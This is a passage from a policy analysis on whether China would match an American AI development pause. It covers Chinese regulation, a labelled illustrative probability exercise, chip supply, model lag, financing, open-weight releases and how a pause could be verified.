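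Kristy Loke, in another part of the same Asia Society report, writes that since 2023 Beijing has consistently tried to both govern and promote AI, with narrow prohibitions and encouragement for everything else. She expects it to treat open-weight models the same way, banning clear misuse and "unchecked capabilities" while continuing to explore tests before release.

This view fits what happened. Officials said they were worried about agents and companion chatbots, and then acted on both, but companies kept releasing models throughout the American pauses.

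The signals may be less informative than they seem, even about which risks Chinese developers will address. Graylin found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, although the head of CAICT had warned about it a year earlier. In July 2026 the British and American government institutes that test AI published an assessment of Moonshot's new model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the London statement, which warned about such attacks, three months before. Three months is a short time to expect results, but a forecaster who expected Chinese safeguards to reflect the statement by that summer would have been wrong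 about Kimi K3.

Risk management can also affect the pace of development, as it would have under the Venice framework. The distinction between the two could quickly disappear if Chinese regulators adopted a strict test before release or a real ban on unchecked capabilities. They have done neither, and it would make sense to revise the forecast if they do. For now this is the most convincing of the three views, although its holders had the advantage of forming it after seeing most of the record.

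### A worked example, for illustration only

Nobody has measured the probabilities in this example. They are invented only to show how much different kinds of evidence can move a forecast.

A forecaster might start with a 20% chance that China would match a verified Western slowdown, and assume that eminent Chinese scientists would sign a joint statement with Western colleagues in 80% of the cases where China would match it and 60% of the cases where it wouldn't. Out of 100 cases, China would match the slowdown in 20, and 16 of those would produce a statement. The other 80 would produce 48 statements. Seeing a statement would therefore raise the chance from 20% to 16/64, or 25%.

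The statement changes the forecast so little because scientists who worry about AI would probably sign it either way. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, here 80 to 60. The table applies the same method to three other events, each starting from 25%.

| Event | Likely if China is willing | Likely if it isn't | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major laboratory delays a release on safety grounds | 30% | 5% | about 67% |
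| No major laboratory does so | 70% | 95% | about 20% |
| A state adviser publicly refuses to slow down | 50% | 80% | about 17% |

A delayed release changes the forecast by far the most, because a company that didn't care about the danger would rarely accept the setback. If no company delays a release, the forecast should lose everything the joint statement added to it. A refusal is only mild evidence against willingness, since advisers often reject in public what their government might later negotiate.

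The forecast depends as much on the starting probability as on the evidence. A sceptic who began at 5% would reach only about 30% after seeing both a joint statement and a delayed release.

Counting the five IDAIS statements as five separate signals would overstate their effect on a forecast. A 20% chance of Chinese cooperation is odds of 1 to 4, and each statement would multiply those odds by 80/60, or 4/3. Five statements would multiply them by about 4.2, so signatures alone would raise the forecast to about 51%.

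The arithmetic is wrong because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each statement is independent evidence of whether China is willing. Andrew Yao signed at all five meetings, and once he had signed in Oxford, his later signatures were predictable whatever the Politburo thought. Suppose a repeat statement by the same circle was 95% likely if China was willing and 93% likely if it wasn't. Four repeats would then raise the chance from 25% to just under 27%.

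Signatures from a new kind of signatory add more evidence. The two CAICT officials who signed in Shanghai work for the institute that drafts the company pledges, so their signatures were partly new evidence. Bad news needs the same discount. The several attacks on Amodei that the Global Times published within a week amount to roughly one refusal. Gao Wen's and Gong Ke's remarks on the same panel also amount to roughly one, and it deserves less weight than the table gives it because Beijing could not have verified the slowdown they rejected.

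Even a delayed release can mislead, because a company may have reasons other than safety. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Suppose a chip shortage alone delays a quarter of releases, and outsiders can't tell the reason. A delay then appears in 47.5% of cases if China is willing and about 29% if it isn't, so seeing one raises the chance that China is willing to only 36%, instead of 67%. A company that wanted foreigners to notice its restraint would have to publish its reasons for a delay, preferably with the test the model failed.

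### Chip supply

Statements are evidence about willingness to pause, while chips, money and the gap with American models are evidence about what Chinese companies could do during a pause. Outsiders can measure those three things more often.

In late 2026 Chinese developers were losing access to chips. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts remote access to foreign data centres at nearly a quarter of China's AI computing supply and smuggled chips at another fifth. The American rules of mid-November make remote access much harder. On 30 November Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, which should make smuggling harder.

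Companies felt the effects at once. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. Wu Yongming of Alibaba said his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. So Tencent, one of China's largest developers, was slowing its training in about the same weeks as Anthropic, but because it was short of chips.

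The shortage won't last for ever. The bank UBS expects Chinese suppliers to provide nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, though the total number may still be small. Graylin's contacts put Huawei's chips about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and only a fifth of the advanced memory that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT produces is usable. If American companies slowed down in 2027, China would have fewer chips to exploit the pause than it probably would two or three years later.

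In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines the other advantages that Americans tend to credit China with and finds that few would matter during a pause. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian, who works at the British research centre GovAI, thinks American anxiety about China is more psychological than technical. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable slowing down, none had a clear answer.

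### The lag behind American models

Estimates of how far Chinese models lag American ones vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% and called this near parity. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3%, based on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year.

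For a pause, a gap in months is more useful than those gaps in scores, because it shows how long a developer can stop before it loses its lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the closed models.

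Harder tests tend to show wider gaps between American and Chinese models. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. By late November the best Chinese model had 47 points on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, against 65 for the best American one, though a recent change in the index's method had slightly hurt Chinese models. Tom's Hardware thought the lag might grow to nine months.

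If Chinese developers are seven to nine months behind, a six-week American delay would be fairly safe. They would also meet each new danger some months after the Americans, so continuing to work through the first six months of an American pause would not show that they were indifferent to the danger.

Chinese laboratories would probably stop catching up at some point during a long pause. Many people believe these laboratories have relied on distilling American models, although several laboratories deny it. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks distillation is clearly part of that model's success but nowhere near all of it. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese companies would have nothing better to copy. To get ahead, they would need new ideas and more computing power, which is in short supply for them.

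### Revenue and open models

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (September 2026) projects that 13 listed Chinese companies will double their spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which is still only 15–20% of the American level. A research team linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, counts more kinds of spending and puts China at about a quarter of the American level, $220 billion against $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026).

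Chinese AI companies trail their American rivals by more in sales than in spending. Rhodium puts the annual recurring revenue of all Chinese models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. According to the Chinese business site Huxiu, ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Moonshot $1 billion, MiniMax $0.8 billion and DeepSeek $0.5 billion. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder has said his company can't afford to train the largest models. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects financing to matter more than chips in the long run, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

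Chinese start-ups are short of money, which makes them unlikely to race past the Americans during a pause but also makes it hard for them to stop. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai don't make a profit and must keep releasing models to raise funds. "Stalling out is an existential risk," Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar says in a Hindustan Times article. A voluntary delay by one of these four would therefore be riskier for the company, and so a stronger signal, than the same delay by Alibaba or Tencent, which have other income.

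The state could change this, but Rhodium expects aggressive state investment to keep favouring chips over frontier laboratories. If Beijing began paying for very large training runs during an American pause, that would be strong evidence that it meant to overtake the United States. Supporting the start-ups while they held models back would be some of the best possible evidence that it was willing to show restraint.

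Chinese companies' reliance on open-weight models makes them less likely to match an American slowdown, at least in releases. They earn little from text models at home, and Graylin reports that foreign demand has become their main source of growth. Alibaba gives Qwen away to sell cloud services, according to Huxiu. Loke thinks openness is also at the centre of Xi's AI strategy, so delaying open releases would hurt Beijing diplomatically as well as commercially. She infers that Beijing doesn't see a lead of a few months as decisive. If she is right, Beijing has less reason to race ahead during an American pause, but also little reason to interrupt its own releases in response.

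That dependence may be weakening. Alibaba has released its large Qwen 4 model only as a closed service, and in July officials were considering limits on foreign access to the strongest Chinese models. A shift towards closed models would be easy to observe and would remove one obstacle to a matching slowdown, because a company can withdraw or restrict a closed model. But the shift might happen for commercial reasons or because of export policy.

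### Whether anyone could check

The calculation above is for a verified slowdown, but nobody can verify one yet. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 25% chance China would match a verified slowdown and a 2% chance it would match an unverified one. If verification has a one in four chance of working, the overall probability is about 8%. Better verification would raise that figure more than further joint statements would.

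Verifying a pause would require checking much more than pretraining, the stage that Anthropic delayed. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share of later training rose from 5% to 55%. Location tracking wouldn't help much, since it doesn't show what a chip is doing.

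Inspectors would have many more companies to watch in China than in America. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in America and a changing group of dozens in China. One Chinese laboratory's restraint is therefore weak evidence about the others, and the 67% in the worked example is probably too high for a single company. The new American chip rules could make inspection even harder. Chinese companies have done much of their frontier training in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, where the host government could in principle look at the records. If that work moves to China, foreign inspectors would need the Chinese government's permission.

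Graylin suggests starting with steps that need little trust. The two countries could agree on a common vocabulary for incidents and accept each other's results from a shared set of tests. He points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies settled rules for avoiding dangerous encounters while expecting to remain adversaries. Shared tests would give each side an indirect check on the other's pace by showing whether its released models had stopped improving, but they would miss any model that a company kept for its own use.

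Some of Graylin's Chinese contacts supported parts of this programme, but they also complained that AI diplomacy has nobody like Henry Kissinger, with standing on both sides. Graylin thinks the American gaps should be filled first, because Washington lacks the negotiators to carry out such a technical arrangement and a political coalition that would sustain it.
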